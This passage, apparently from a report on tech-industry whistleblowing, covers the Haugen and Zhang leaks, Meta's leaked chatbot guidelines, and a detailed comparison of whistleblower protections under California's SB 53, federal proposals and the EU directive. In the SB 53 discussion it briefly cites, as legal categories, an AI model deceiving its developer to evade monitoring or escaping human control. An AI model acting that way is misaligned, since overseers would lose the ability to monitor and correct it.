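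Facebook did not dispute her facts, but said it had specialist teams for this work and had taken down more than 150 networks of fake accounts. Zhang compared this to being asked whether you washed the dishes yesterday and replying that you always make the dishes a priority. Her comparison was fair, because a worldwide total could not explain a year's delay in Honduras.

Seven months after the memo leaked, Zhang went public herself. She gave documents to Julia Carrie Wong, a Guardian reporter she had known for some time. Wong's articles had far less effect than the leak that autumn, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *A tale of two Facebook leaks*.

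### How Frances Haugen took Facebook's research to regulators and the press

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager working on political misinformation. In late 2020, Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter, messaged dozens of Facebook employees on LinkedIn. He heard nothing for a month, according to Stelter's *How a LinkedIn message paved the way for ‘The Facebook Files’*. Haugen answered on the day Facebook dissolved her team, Civic Integrity. She said she had lost faith that the company would fix its problems by itself, in a conversation with Horwitz printed in Hendrix (2022), *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*.

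Haugen and Horwitz first met on a hiking trail in Oakland that December. Haugen told a columnist, whose article ran in Deccan Herald, that she had "auditioned" Horwitz for a while. She liked that he had written about Facebook's part in spreading Hindu nationalist violence in India, because she worried most about poorer countries.

For some months she went slowly and sometimes stopped answering him. After her team closed, she worked on counter-espionage alongside former FBI agents, and she assumed someone might be watching her devices. Then she moved to Puerto Rico for her health and learned that Facebook did not let staff live in US territories. She had to move back or leave the company within about a month. Horwitz flew out, and they spent her last three weeks going through as much of Facebook's internal network as they could.

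Her legal team said she photographed documents on her screen with her phone because downloading them was more likely to attract attention. Many had nothing to do with her job, including an old slideshow that Instagram's leaders had prepared for Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. Almost every morning she expected someone to catch her, and both she and Horwitz were surprised that nobody did.

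Horwitz said he could not ask her to take particular documents, but admitted "pushing" her with questions about what mattered. The difference is fairly small in practice, since a source who knows what interests a reporter can guess which documents he would like.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | Haugen and Horwitz meet |
| May 2021 | She leaves Facebook |
| 13 September 2021 | The Journal begins its series, which runs to 11 main articles |
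| 3 October 2021 | She gives her name on the television programme *60 Minutes* |
| 5 October 2021 | She testifies to a Senate subcommittee |
| 7 October 2021 | She offers the documents to a wider group of news organisations |

She did not decide to go public until August. Her lawyers told her it was "delusional" to think Facebook would not name her, because its records showed who had opened which documents. She could at least introduce herself if she came forward first.

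Fortune (2021) estimated that Haugen gave the Securities and Exchange Commission thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of pages. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints, arguing that what Facebook told investors contradicted its own research. TIME reported that she also gave the documents to Congress. She used informal channels as well, and was in contact with a reporter months before she filed anything. *60 Minutes* later published some of the letters that accompanied her filings, and she says she never authorised their publication.

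Haugen's legal help was patchier than it looked from outside. She did not know how to compare whistleblower lawyers, and rival groups disputed who should represent her. Some people told her she would go to prison. Horwitz thought this absurd, since she had no security clearance and nobody had been jailed for anything similar, but as her reporter he could not advise her. She had no media training until five days before she filmed her television interview. She later said she felt guilty that others were copying her approach.

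The best-known finding in her documents was that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the Journal had presented its research selectively. The figure described only girls who already had body image issues. For 11 of the 12 problems on the same slide, more of the girls who struggled with the problem thought Instagram had helped than thought it had harmed. The correction was fair, and without it the headlines would have misled readers. But the finding still stood, and outsiders could check its context only because someone had leaked the slide and Facebook then published it.

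Facebook also said that Haugen's testimony "just doesn't reflect the company we know". It objected more broadly that nobody could judge the company fairly from a selection of its documents. Any leaker chooses what to release, and Haugen had chosen material that worried her. But Facebook had the rest and could have released any documents that supported a different view of the company.

The documents also made former Facebook employees easier to interview. Horwitz said non-disclosure agreements had kept many of them quiet before the leak. Afterwards, he could call them and say he had already seen their work, and many talked.

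Changes in law are harder to credit to Haugen. She has said she is proud that Europe passed whistleblower laws as a result of her disclosures, but the European Union had already adopted its whistleblower directive in 2019. A year before she testified, it had also proposed the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess their risks and open data to researchers. Lawmakers were still finishing that act when she advised them, so she may have helped to strengthen or speed it. Congress passed no comparable law, and no SEC enforcement action based on her filings appears to have become public.

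Two weeks after the Journal began publishing, Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children. A group of state attorneys general began investigating Instagram that November, and dozens of states sued the company in 2023.

Haugen thought the American public had missed the main point. She thought the important documents were about countries where most people used the internet mainly through Facebook and the company spent very little on safety. She told reporters that the Journal could have published more on this. Zhang's documents covered the same subject, which probably helps explain why they attracted less attention in the United States.

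Peiter Zatko, whom Twitter dismissed as head of security in January 2022, took his concerns to the authorities first. That July he sent complaints to the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), alleging that the company had misled regulators and its own board about serious security weaknesses. The Washington Post and CNN published the material in August after getting copies from Congress, and he testified to the Senate in September. Twitter said it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his account inaccurate. Regulators had his complaints for several weeks before Twitter had to answer them in public, and his allegations that Twitter had breached an earlier FTC order gave that agency something specific to check. But most people learned of his allegations from a leak, as with the SEC complaint about OpenAI's contracts.

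### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021. In August 2025 Horwitz, by then at Reuters, reported on another internal document, this one more than 200 pages long. It contained guidelines for staff and contractors on what Meta's AI chatbots could acceptably say. One rule allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Others let bots give false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Reuters reported that Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the standards.

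Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta did not revise some other passages that Reuters had pointed out, and it declined to share the revised document.

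Senior reviewers may have approved the 200 pages without reading each example. It is harder to believe that whoever wrote these examples made a mistake, because the same document forbade bots to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The writers had thought about the subject and decided where to draw the line. Only Meta's logs could show how often chatbots actually talked to children this way.

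Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the next day and asked Meta for its drafts and the names of those responsible. Later that month, 44 attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies that they would be held responsible for harm to children. Meta then said it was training its chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm or suicide with teenagers, and limited which AI characters they could use. In September, the FTC ordered Meta, OpenAI and five other companies to explain how they tested the effects of companion chatbots on children. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in October to ban such companions for minors. In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

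Reuters' story was one of several causes of these steps. In the same months, parents whose children had died after long conversations with chatbots were suing AI companies and testifying to Congress. The parents had evidence of what chatbots had said, and the leak added something they could not have obtained, a company's own standards for what to allow. Few warnings about AI safety are as easy to judge as this one, because a senator could understand the rule without knowing how a model works.

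### Narrower access and its cost

Before Haugen's documents came out, Facebook's staff had already noticed the company becoming more guarded. Zhang said in May 2021 that she had been able to discuss her work with a vice president even as a very junior employee, but that fear of leaks was changing this. When Haugen acknowledged that some former colleagues blamed her for ending a "golden age" of openness, Horwitz replied that people had been saying that age was over before she did anything.

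Her leak sped up the change and made it more formal. In October 2021 Facebook told staff that it would restrict who could read Workplace groups on subjects such as platform safety and elections, according to Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*. The Independent reported that an engineering director wrote that the leaks were "often taken out of context" and that outsiders therefore misunderstood the teams' work. The company also argued that leaks hurt morale and made the teams less effective. That is believable, since people write less frankly if they expect newspapers to print their words.

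A new system called the Integrity Umbrella kept a list of employees who worked on these problems and automatically let them into the private groups. According to *Meta facebook leak lockdown* (2021), several of them pointed out that it would not have stopped Haugen, because she worked in that division when she collected her documents. It might still have made collecting them harder in her last weeks, if it had closed off material from teams such as Instagram. Facebook's more obvious failure was not noticing that an employee was opening a great many documents unrelated to her job. It could have watched for that without shutting out thousands of other people.

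Monitoring also causes problems. Mitchell set off Google's alarm by searching her own email, and by 2026 OpenAI's leak investigators were asking researchers to unlock their personal phones.

Facebook also told some researchers to separate what their data supported from their own opinions, and to get approval from more managers before starting a project. Separating data from opinion is ordinary good practice, but requiring more approvals gives more people a chance to stop a study whose results might be embarrassing.

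Zhang's work is the clearest example of how restricting employees' access to information can do harm. Finding fake political accounts was not her job, and she believed nobody else at Facebook looked for them until someone outside the company complained. A rule that let employees see only what their own work required might well have prevented her memo from leaking, because she might never have found the network in Honduras. At Google, secrecy about Dragonfly kept the project out of the press for about 18 months, but it also hid a data system from the people responsible for privacy.

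Nobody appears to have published a count of leaks or internal warnings at either company before and after it restricted access. Nieman Lab's *After a flood of leaks, the company formerly known as Facebook* (2021) quotes a judgement from that November that Haugen's documents had not yet meaningfully changed Meta's products but had lastingly changed how its research and integrity teams worked. The restrictions did not stop all leaks, since the chatbot standards leaked four years later.

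In September 2025, current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents about the company's research on children in virtual reality. They alleged that after Haugen's disclosures, Meta had lawyers screen sensitive research and sometimes discouraged staff from collecting evidence of harm. Meta denied this, called the examples selective, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on safety and well-being in its virtual reality division since 2022. Readers cannot tell from that number which studies the lawyers changed or which ones researchers decided not to propose. If the employees are right, Meta's own files would lack evidence of some of the harms they worried about, so its managers could not have found it there either.

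## What whistleblower law protects when the disclosure is informal

Legal protection for an American whistleblower depends mostly on who receives the information and whether it concerns a breach of the law. The formality of the disclosure matters less, so even a remark to a manager over lunch can count as a protected report. Frances Haugen gave Facebook's documents to both the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and a reporter. Several laws protect an employee who takes documents to the SEC, but almost none protect one who takes them to a reporter, and even a long, careful memo to a journalist usually doesn't qualify.

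No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal think tank LawAI, describes a patchwork of protections. Congress has passed separate laws for industries such as railways and food processing, but not for AI. States have their own statutes, and courts sometimes stop employers from dismissing people for reasons that violate "public policy", though it is hard to predict when. Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, so that state's labour code matters most.

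For each law, an employee with a concern needs to know whether it covers her, what she may disclose, whom she may tell, and what remedies she has if her employer punishes her.

### California's general statute

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers employees in every industry but not contractors, whom AI companies often use to test models. An employee may disclose information if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that it reveals a violation of a statute or a government rule, even if she turns out to be wrong.

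Under Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), an employee may report a violation to a government or law enforcement agency, "a person with authority over the employee", or another employee who can "investigate, discover, or correct" it. She may also testify to a public body holding an inquiry. If the company retaliates, she can sue for compensation and legal fees, and the company may have to pay her a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

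The statute does not require a written report. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that telling someone about a violation they already know about still counts as a disclosure. This helps people who raise concerns in conversation, since they often don't know how much the listener knows.

The section also forbids retaliation "because the employer believes that the employee disclosed or may disclose information" to one of these recipients. Suppose a manager hears that an engineer has been complaining at parties about an illegal test. The section does not protect those complaints, but if the company dismisses her because it fears that she will call the state next, it may still have broken the law.

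The main exception concerns trade secrets. The section does not apply to "actions by employers against employees who violate" the confidentiality of trade secret information. If an employee describes a model's design while reporting a violation, her employer can therefore argue that she has lost her protection.

### What SB 53 added

California's governor approved SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The law's whistleblower sections took effect in January 2026 and apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties.

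The law created a new right for "covered employees", whom it defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include theft of model weights that causes harm, and loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

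It is unclear how many people count as covered employees. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that the definition could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may eventually decide, but an engineer may have to choose whether to speak before then, without knowing whether the law covers them.

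A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that comes from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. This was the biggest gap in California's older statute, but the threshold is high. Under the definitions that FindLaw reproduces, a catastrophic risk must be a foreseeable risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

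- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical model, which a user could direct to carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage, would not qualify because the damage is too small and a person is directing the attacks. LawAI points out that human-directed attacks fall outside this part of the definition regardless of the damage.

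SB 53 probably helps more employees through the duties it places on developers. Large developers must now publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Breaking these rules violates state law, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation to a permitted recipient, whether or not she is a covered employee.

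The approval Microsoft skipped when it tested GPT-4 in India was required by a private arrangement with OpenAI. If a large developer now writes such an approval into its published framework and then skips it, its employees can report a violation of law. This gives companies some reason to write vague frameworks, which would leave employees with fewer clear violations to report.

Under section 1107.1, as published by FindLaw, a covered employee may take her concern to the state's Attorney General, "a federal authority", a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. LawAI doubts that members of Congress count as a federal authority. The law does not expressly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency.

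Large developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. The company must update the person who made the report every month and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the report accuses. An employee can use this process if she reports in good faith, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. So an employee with a sincere but poorly supported worry can use the process properly and still have no claim under this section if the company identifies and punishes her.

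The available remedies are disputed. The section mentions legal fees and lets a court order temporary relief, such as keeping the employee in her job while the case continues. The judge must consider "the chilling effect on other covered employees". Two whistleblower lawyers, in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), criticize the law for not expressly allowing compensation for lost income or distress. LawAI expects that an employee who wins would get damages. Someone who reports a violation can probably avoid this uncertainty by also suing under section 1102.5, since the remedies can be combined. The uncertainty matters more for someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

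SB 53 prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures to the recipients it lists. An ordinary confidentiality agreement can still forbid a conversation with a reporter. The two lawyers also write that the law prohibits contracts that stop employees from speaking publicly, but that is broader than the text.

Section 1102.5 protects an employee from retaliation for a family member's report under that section, but SB 53 has no equivalent protection for reports of dangers that break no law. LawAI thinks this gap could discourage people from reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

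Starting in January 2027, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Attorney General to publish an annual anonymized summary of covered employees' reports. These summaries should give the first official indication of whether anyone uses the law.

### Securities reports and trade secrets

The whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024 relied on the SEC's Rule 21F-17. It forbids anyone from stopping or hindering a person's communication with the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule protects anyone with such information, not just employees, and the SEC has applied it to both private and public companies. The agency enforces the rule itself, usually through fines, so the person the company tried to silence gets no compensation from it.

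Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, an employee who faces retaliation for reporting a securities violation to the SEC can sue and recover double back pay. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the act does not protect someone who complained only inside the company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 does protect internal complaints, but mainly at publicly traded companies, and the complaint must concern securities rules or certain kinds of fraud. These laws cover an AI safety problem only if the company has misled investors about it, as Haugen's lawyers argued Facebook had done with its research.

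The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from civil and criminal liability under trade secret law when they disclose information "in confidence" to a lawyer or to a government official at any level, directly or through someone else. The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity prevents a company from winning a trade secret lawsuit over such a report, but not from firing the person who made it.

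An employee whose disclosure includes a trade secret may be protected by one of these laws but not another. SB 53 protects a covered employee from dismissal if she tells the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. But because she suspects no violation, she may not have the federal immunity for revealing the trade secret. An employee who reports a violation under section 1102.5 has that immunity, but the section's trade secret exception may allow her employer to dismiss her. SB 53's own section contains no such exception. These gaps would matter a great deal in a dispute such as the one over readable reasoning at OpenAI, where describing the danger meant revealing the design. The safest first conversation is probably with a lawyer, since the immunity covers telling a lawyer about a suspected violation.

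### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. LawAI notes that it covers contractors as well as employees, and that it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law. Serious harm to a single person can be enough, compared with more than 50 people under SB 53. The state's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law that takes effect in January 2027, does not appear to add whistleblower protection, but employees will be able to report violations of it under the general statute.

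Illinois also has a general statute, which protects an employee with a "good faith belief" that her employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Unlike California's law, it lists board members among the people she may tell. She therefore does not depend on SB 315, the state's frontier AI measure, for basic protection. The general statute could also protect her if she reports a breach of any duty that SB 315 imposes.

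### The European directive

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, covers far more people than any of the American laws. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and directors, including non-executive directors. It also covers a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation for the report.

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects insiders who report breaches of EU law in the areas it covers. From August 2026, these include breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems. Insiders must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. The directive doesn't cover concerns that a lawful risk is too great. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may be a breach.

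A whistleblower can go to the company's reporting channel or directly to a public authority. She can also go public, for example through a newspaper, in three situations:

1. She has already reported to an authority, with or without first reporting internally, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, which normally means three months.
2. She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as a risk of irreversible damage.
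3. She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

A whistleblower who meets the conditions is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She can also seek compensation and temporary relief from a court. Each member state has written its own version of these rules. They mainly help people who work in European offices, and an engineer employed in San Francisco could not normally rely on them.

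The "Right to Warn" letter left open who decides when internal processes have failed. The directive's conditions for public disclosure give a rough answer. The employee decides first, but a court can later review whether her grounds were reasonable. Because she bears the risk of being wrong, the directive protects her much better after a regulator has been silent for three months than in a sudden emergency that only she has noticed.

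### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (US Congress, 2025) in May 2025. The federal bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire technology comparable to the state of the art. An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

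The danger clause doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or a violation of law. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the test as good faith, but the bill is slightly stricter because the person must "reasonably" believe that the conduct qualifies.

Under the bill, a whistleblower could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, she could tell a supervisor or anyone working for the employer who she reasonably believes can investigate or deal with the problem. The bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so a company might argue that an employee who copied files without permission had lost her protection.

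If her employer retaliated, she would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. She would probably have 90 days to do so, because the bill uses the procedures of an aviation safety law with that deadline. If the Secretary had not decided within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. Unlike a successful SEC whistleblower, she would get no reward for the information.

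No contract could waive these rights or force an employee into arbitration first. The ban would have made an exit agreement like OpenAI's unenforceable against a former employee who told Congress about a danger, but it would not have freed her to criticize the company on television.

### Supporters' and sceptics' concerns about the bill

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want many changes. They object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say appear in no other federal whistleblower law. An employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The company could call almost anything it did an appropriate response. A company lawyer might even cite OpenAI executives' reply to the warning about monitoring, that the tests had to go ahead. Gitau and colleagues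 would protect reports of the danger itself, as the law for federal employees has done for decades.

They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. Without this change, an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have no federal protection unless the breach also violated federal law or posed a substantial danger. If a researcher at an outside evaluator discovered that a developer had misreported test results, neither the bill nor SB 53 would clearly protect her from the developer, because she works for the evaluator. The developer might stop working with her employer or ask for someone else to run the next test.

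Several other proposals concern pressure that employers can apply without dismissing anyone. One would have the bill mention equity and visa status explicitly, and another would have it prohibit contracts that discourage reporting, as Rule 21F-17 does. A proposed fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue would mean up to $200 million per violation for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, compared with $10,000 in California. Another proposal would protect public disclosure if other reports have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent.

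That last proposal faces the same objection as the "Right to Warn" letter, that public disclosures can help competitors and attackers. In its guide to designing such laws, LawAI adds that if a law protected every disclosure, a company could obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring the competitor's staff. The bill avoids most of this risk by protecting only reports to officials and people inside the company. A public-disclosure clause would need to exclude technical details that the public does not need to understand the danger.

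The bill is also very broad. It defines an employer as almost anyone in commerce who pays a worker, and its definition of AI includes systems that learn from data. It excludes common products that contain AI, such as word processors, but a hospital or bank could still face a claim over how it used a prediction tool. This may be desirable, since such tools can hurt people too, but it is an odd fit for a bill whose supporters usually talk about frontier developers and rarely discuss its breadth. A smaller company could reasonably complain that it cannot tell which disagreements about safety the bill would cover.

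Public opposition to whistleblower protection for AI workers has been fairly mild. LawAI observed in 2025 that even some people who usually oppose AI regulation had accepted the idea. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office. By June 2026, the bill still had not left the committee.

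In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the AI whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. The attempt evidently failed, since the bill was still pending on 5 November. Earlier in September, Senator Rand Paul had blocked a different bill this way that would have required an emergency shutdown switch in advanced AI systems. He said Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A senator could make the same argument against the whistleblower bill, but Paul's objection to a shutdown switch doesn't show whether he would oppose protecting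 employees.

The whistleblower bill does not appear to have had a vote by early December. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse. Grassley or another member would then have to reintroduce it under a new number, and it would have to go through committee again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so the committees will have new leaders. The bill has sponsors from both parties, which should make it easier to revive, though the new leaders will have many other AI proposals to consider.

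One of those proposals, the FRONTIER Act, could affect SB 53. The House bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Its Democratic author was reportedly rewriting it in November to override only weaker state laws. If Congress replaced SB 53's safety duties, section 1102.5 would still protect Californians who reported breaches of the new federal duties, because it also covers federal law. It is less clear whether covered employees would keep their right to report dangers that break no law.

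### One disclosure made in five ways

Suppose an engineer runs safety tests for a large AI developer in San Francisco. She learns that colleagues have tested a dangerous model without approval from the company's safety committee. The company's published framework requires this approval, so skipping it violates SB 53. The table shows whether each law would protect her for each of five ways she might disclose this. The European column assumes that she works in an EU office instead and that the test also breached the AI Act.

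| What she does | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | Trade secret immunity | EU directive | Proposed federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions it at a dinner | No, unless the company punishes her because it fears a protected report | No | No | No | No |
| Tells an outside director in a hallway | Uncertain | Uncertain | No | Uncertain | Uncertain, but more likely than in California |
| Messages an outside researcher | No | No | Uncertain if the researcher is to pass it to an official; otherwise no | Probably no | No |
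| Gives documents to a reporter | No | No | No | Yes, but only under the conditions for public disclosure | No |
| Reports to the state Attorney General | Yes | Yes, if she is a covered employee | Yes, if she does it in confidence | No, but a report to the right European authority would count | Uncertain |

Rule 21F-17 is not in the table because she never approaches the SEC. "No" means only that the law in that column would not protect her. A California court might still rule that firing her violated public policy, or refuse to enforce her confidentiality agreement, but she could not count on either.

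The hallway conversation is the most frustrating case. An outside director is not her colleague and does not supervise her. A court might well accept him as "a person with authority over the employee", because the board as a whole has power over everyone in the company, but the company's lawyer would point out that he usually cannot give her an order by himself. If she used the company's anonymous reporting process, her concern would reach the same director within three months and she would have a much firmer claim to protection. The federal bill would help her more than California's laws do, because she would need only a reasonable belief that someone working for the company could act on the problem, though the company could still dispute whether an outside director "works for" it.

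An engineer who messages a researcher about a safety concern gets little legal protection, even if the researcher is the person best able to understand the problem. If he worked for a government AI institute, section 1102.5 would probably protect her, because she would be telling an agency. It would not protect her if she sent the same message to a friend at a nonprofit. The trade secret immunity covers indirect disclosure to an official, so it might apply if she asked him to pass the information to one in confidence, but she would be unwise to risk her career on it.

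The report to the Attorney General is the only one of the five that California's laws clearly protect. The federal bill's protection is less clear, because the bill refers to law enforcement agencies without mentioning state attorneys general, and a breach of SB 53 is not a breach of federal law. Under that bill, she might have to show that the company had also failed to respond appropriately to a danger.

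Her position would be much weaker if the approval rule appeared only in an internal handbook and not in the published framework, because skipping it would then probably be legal. Section 1102.5 would not protect her, even if she went to the Attorney General, unless she reasonably believed that the test broke some other law. Without that belief, she would need to be a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a catastrophic danger. The framework is public, but the engineer may not know whether the lawyers who wrote it meant to include the step her colleagues skipped.

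### What changes when a director knows

A director who hears about the test can act on it without relying on a whistleblower law. Telling fellow directors or the board's lawyers is part of the job, and the director can also put the matter on the board's agenda, question executives and ask for an outside inquiry. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a director may inspect company records for purposes reasonably related to the role.

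The information also gives the director a duty. Since a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark, Delaware courts have held that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. A director can be personally liable if he knows about clear signs of serious wrongdoing and deliberately ignores them. Shareholders rarely win such cases, because they must show bad faith, not just poor judgement. But once an employee has told a director about a skipped safety approval, he can no longer claim ignorance. A sensible director would at least ask for the paperwork, as Helen Toner did over the GPT-4 approvals.

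An employee has neither these powers nor, usually, this duty. She may lose her job for telling an outsider what a director could ask to see. But a director who discloses information outside the company has less legal protection than an employee. He owes the company a duty of confidentiality, and giving board papers to a reporter would usually breach it. LawAI notes that neither SB 53 nor the rest of California's Labor Code covers board members. The federal bill covers employees and independent contractors, so an outside director could not be confident that it would protect him either.

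Troublesome directors are usually voted out or persuaded to resign, and American whistleblower law does little to prevent this. Toner believed that Sam Altman was trying to force her off OpenAI's board in 2023. Even if she was right, California's whistleblower laws would not have helped her, because she was not an employee. The European directive could protect a director in her position who was removed for reporting a breach.

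### Proving why the company acted

Employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for reporting a problem. In many American employment cases, the worker ultimately has to show that the employer's stated reason is false or a cover for the real one. California's Supreme Court rejected this approach for section 1102.5 in 2022, in a case brought by Wallen Lawson, a manager at a paint company. Lawson had reported his supervisor for telling him to ruin the colour of paint that was not selling, and the company later dismissed him after poor performance reviews.

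In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, Kruger, writing for the court, set out the proper test in two steps. The employee must first show that retaliation was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the decision. The employer must then show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing "for legitimate, independent reasons". An employee can therefore win even if the company also had a real complaint about her, unless the company proves that the complaint alone would have led to the same decision.

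| Law | What the employee must show | What the employer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | Her report probably contributed to the punishment | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway |
| SB 53 | The same | The same |
| Proposed federal bill | The same | The same |
| EU directive | She made a protected report and then suffered harm | It had duly justified grounds for its action |

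Rule 21F-17 and the trade secret immunity work differently because neither depends on why a company dismissed someone. To enforce the rule, the SEC has to prove that a company tried to impede a report. A person who claims the immunity usually has to show that her disclosure met its conditions.

These tests favor employees, but they apply only after the employee has identified a protected disclosure. The safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 could have won under section 1102.5 without disproving the company's claim of sexual discrimination, but only if she first showed that her objections to "adult mode" concerned something she reasonably believed was illegal. A worry that a lawful product would hurt children would probably not have been enough.

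An informal conversation can also give the employer an independent reason for dismissal. Suppose the engineer messages an outside researcher on Monday to ask whether her worry is sound, and reports the test to the Attorney General on Friday. The company learns of both and dismisses her two weeks later, citing only the message. The timing helps her show that the official report contributed to her dismissal. But if the company has dismissed four other people for similar messages, it has a good chance of proving that it would have dismissed her anyway, whereas if it only warned them, she will probably win.

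A lawsuit over a dismissal like those at OpenAI in October 2026 could therefore depend on how the company had treated other employees who used Signal for work. An employee usually does not have records of that treatment when she decides whether to sue, and has to ask a court to make the company produce them.

Asking a knowledgeable friend before accusing an employer of breaking the law is sensible and prevents some mistaken reports, but it is also the step most likely to break a confidentiality agreement. Under SB 53, temporary relief does not stop a developer from dismissing someone for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". A court would have to decide whether a message asking for advice about a report is unrelated to that report.

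Gitau and colleagues propose presuming retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company can show otherwise. This would help the engineer, who currently has to show the connection herself. Employers could object that someone who expects to be fired for poor work might file a report to make firing her harder. The company could still fire her for poor work, but it would need good records of it from before her report.

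An employee who discloses a concern in conversation may also have to prove that she did so. The director may remember the hallway conversation as a vague complaint, or not remember it. A short e-mail to him the same day would record the date and what she said. It would also leave a copy on the company's server, where an investigator looking for leaks could find it.

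## Company reporting channels and the evidence on whether they work

Employees get the strongest legal protection when they use an official channel, and the most accessible one is usually their own company's. OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, a month before its exit agreements became public, according to OpenAI (2026). It published a three-page policy on raising concerns that October and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026.

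### How OpenAI handles a report

OpenAI's current policy (OpenAI, 2026) separates misconduct from safety concerns. Staff can report misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal or security teams, or the Compliance team, which also runs the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, checks that the team handling it has no conflict of interest, and normally updates the employee within 30 days. It may tell the board's Audit Committee about serious allegations.

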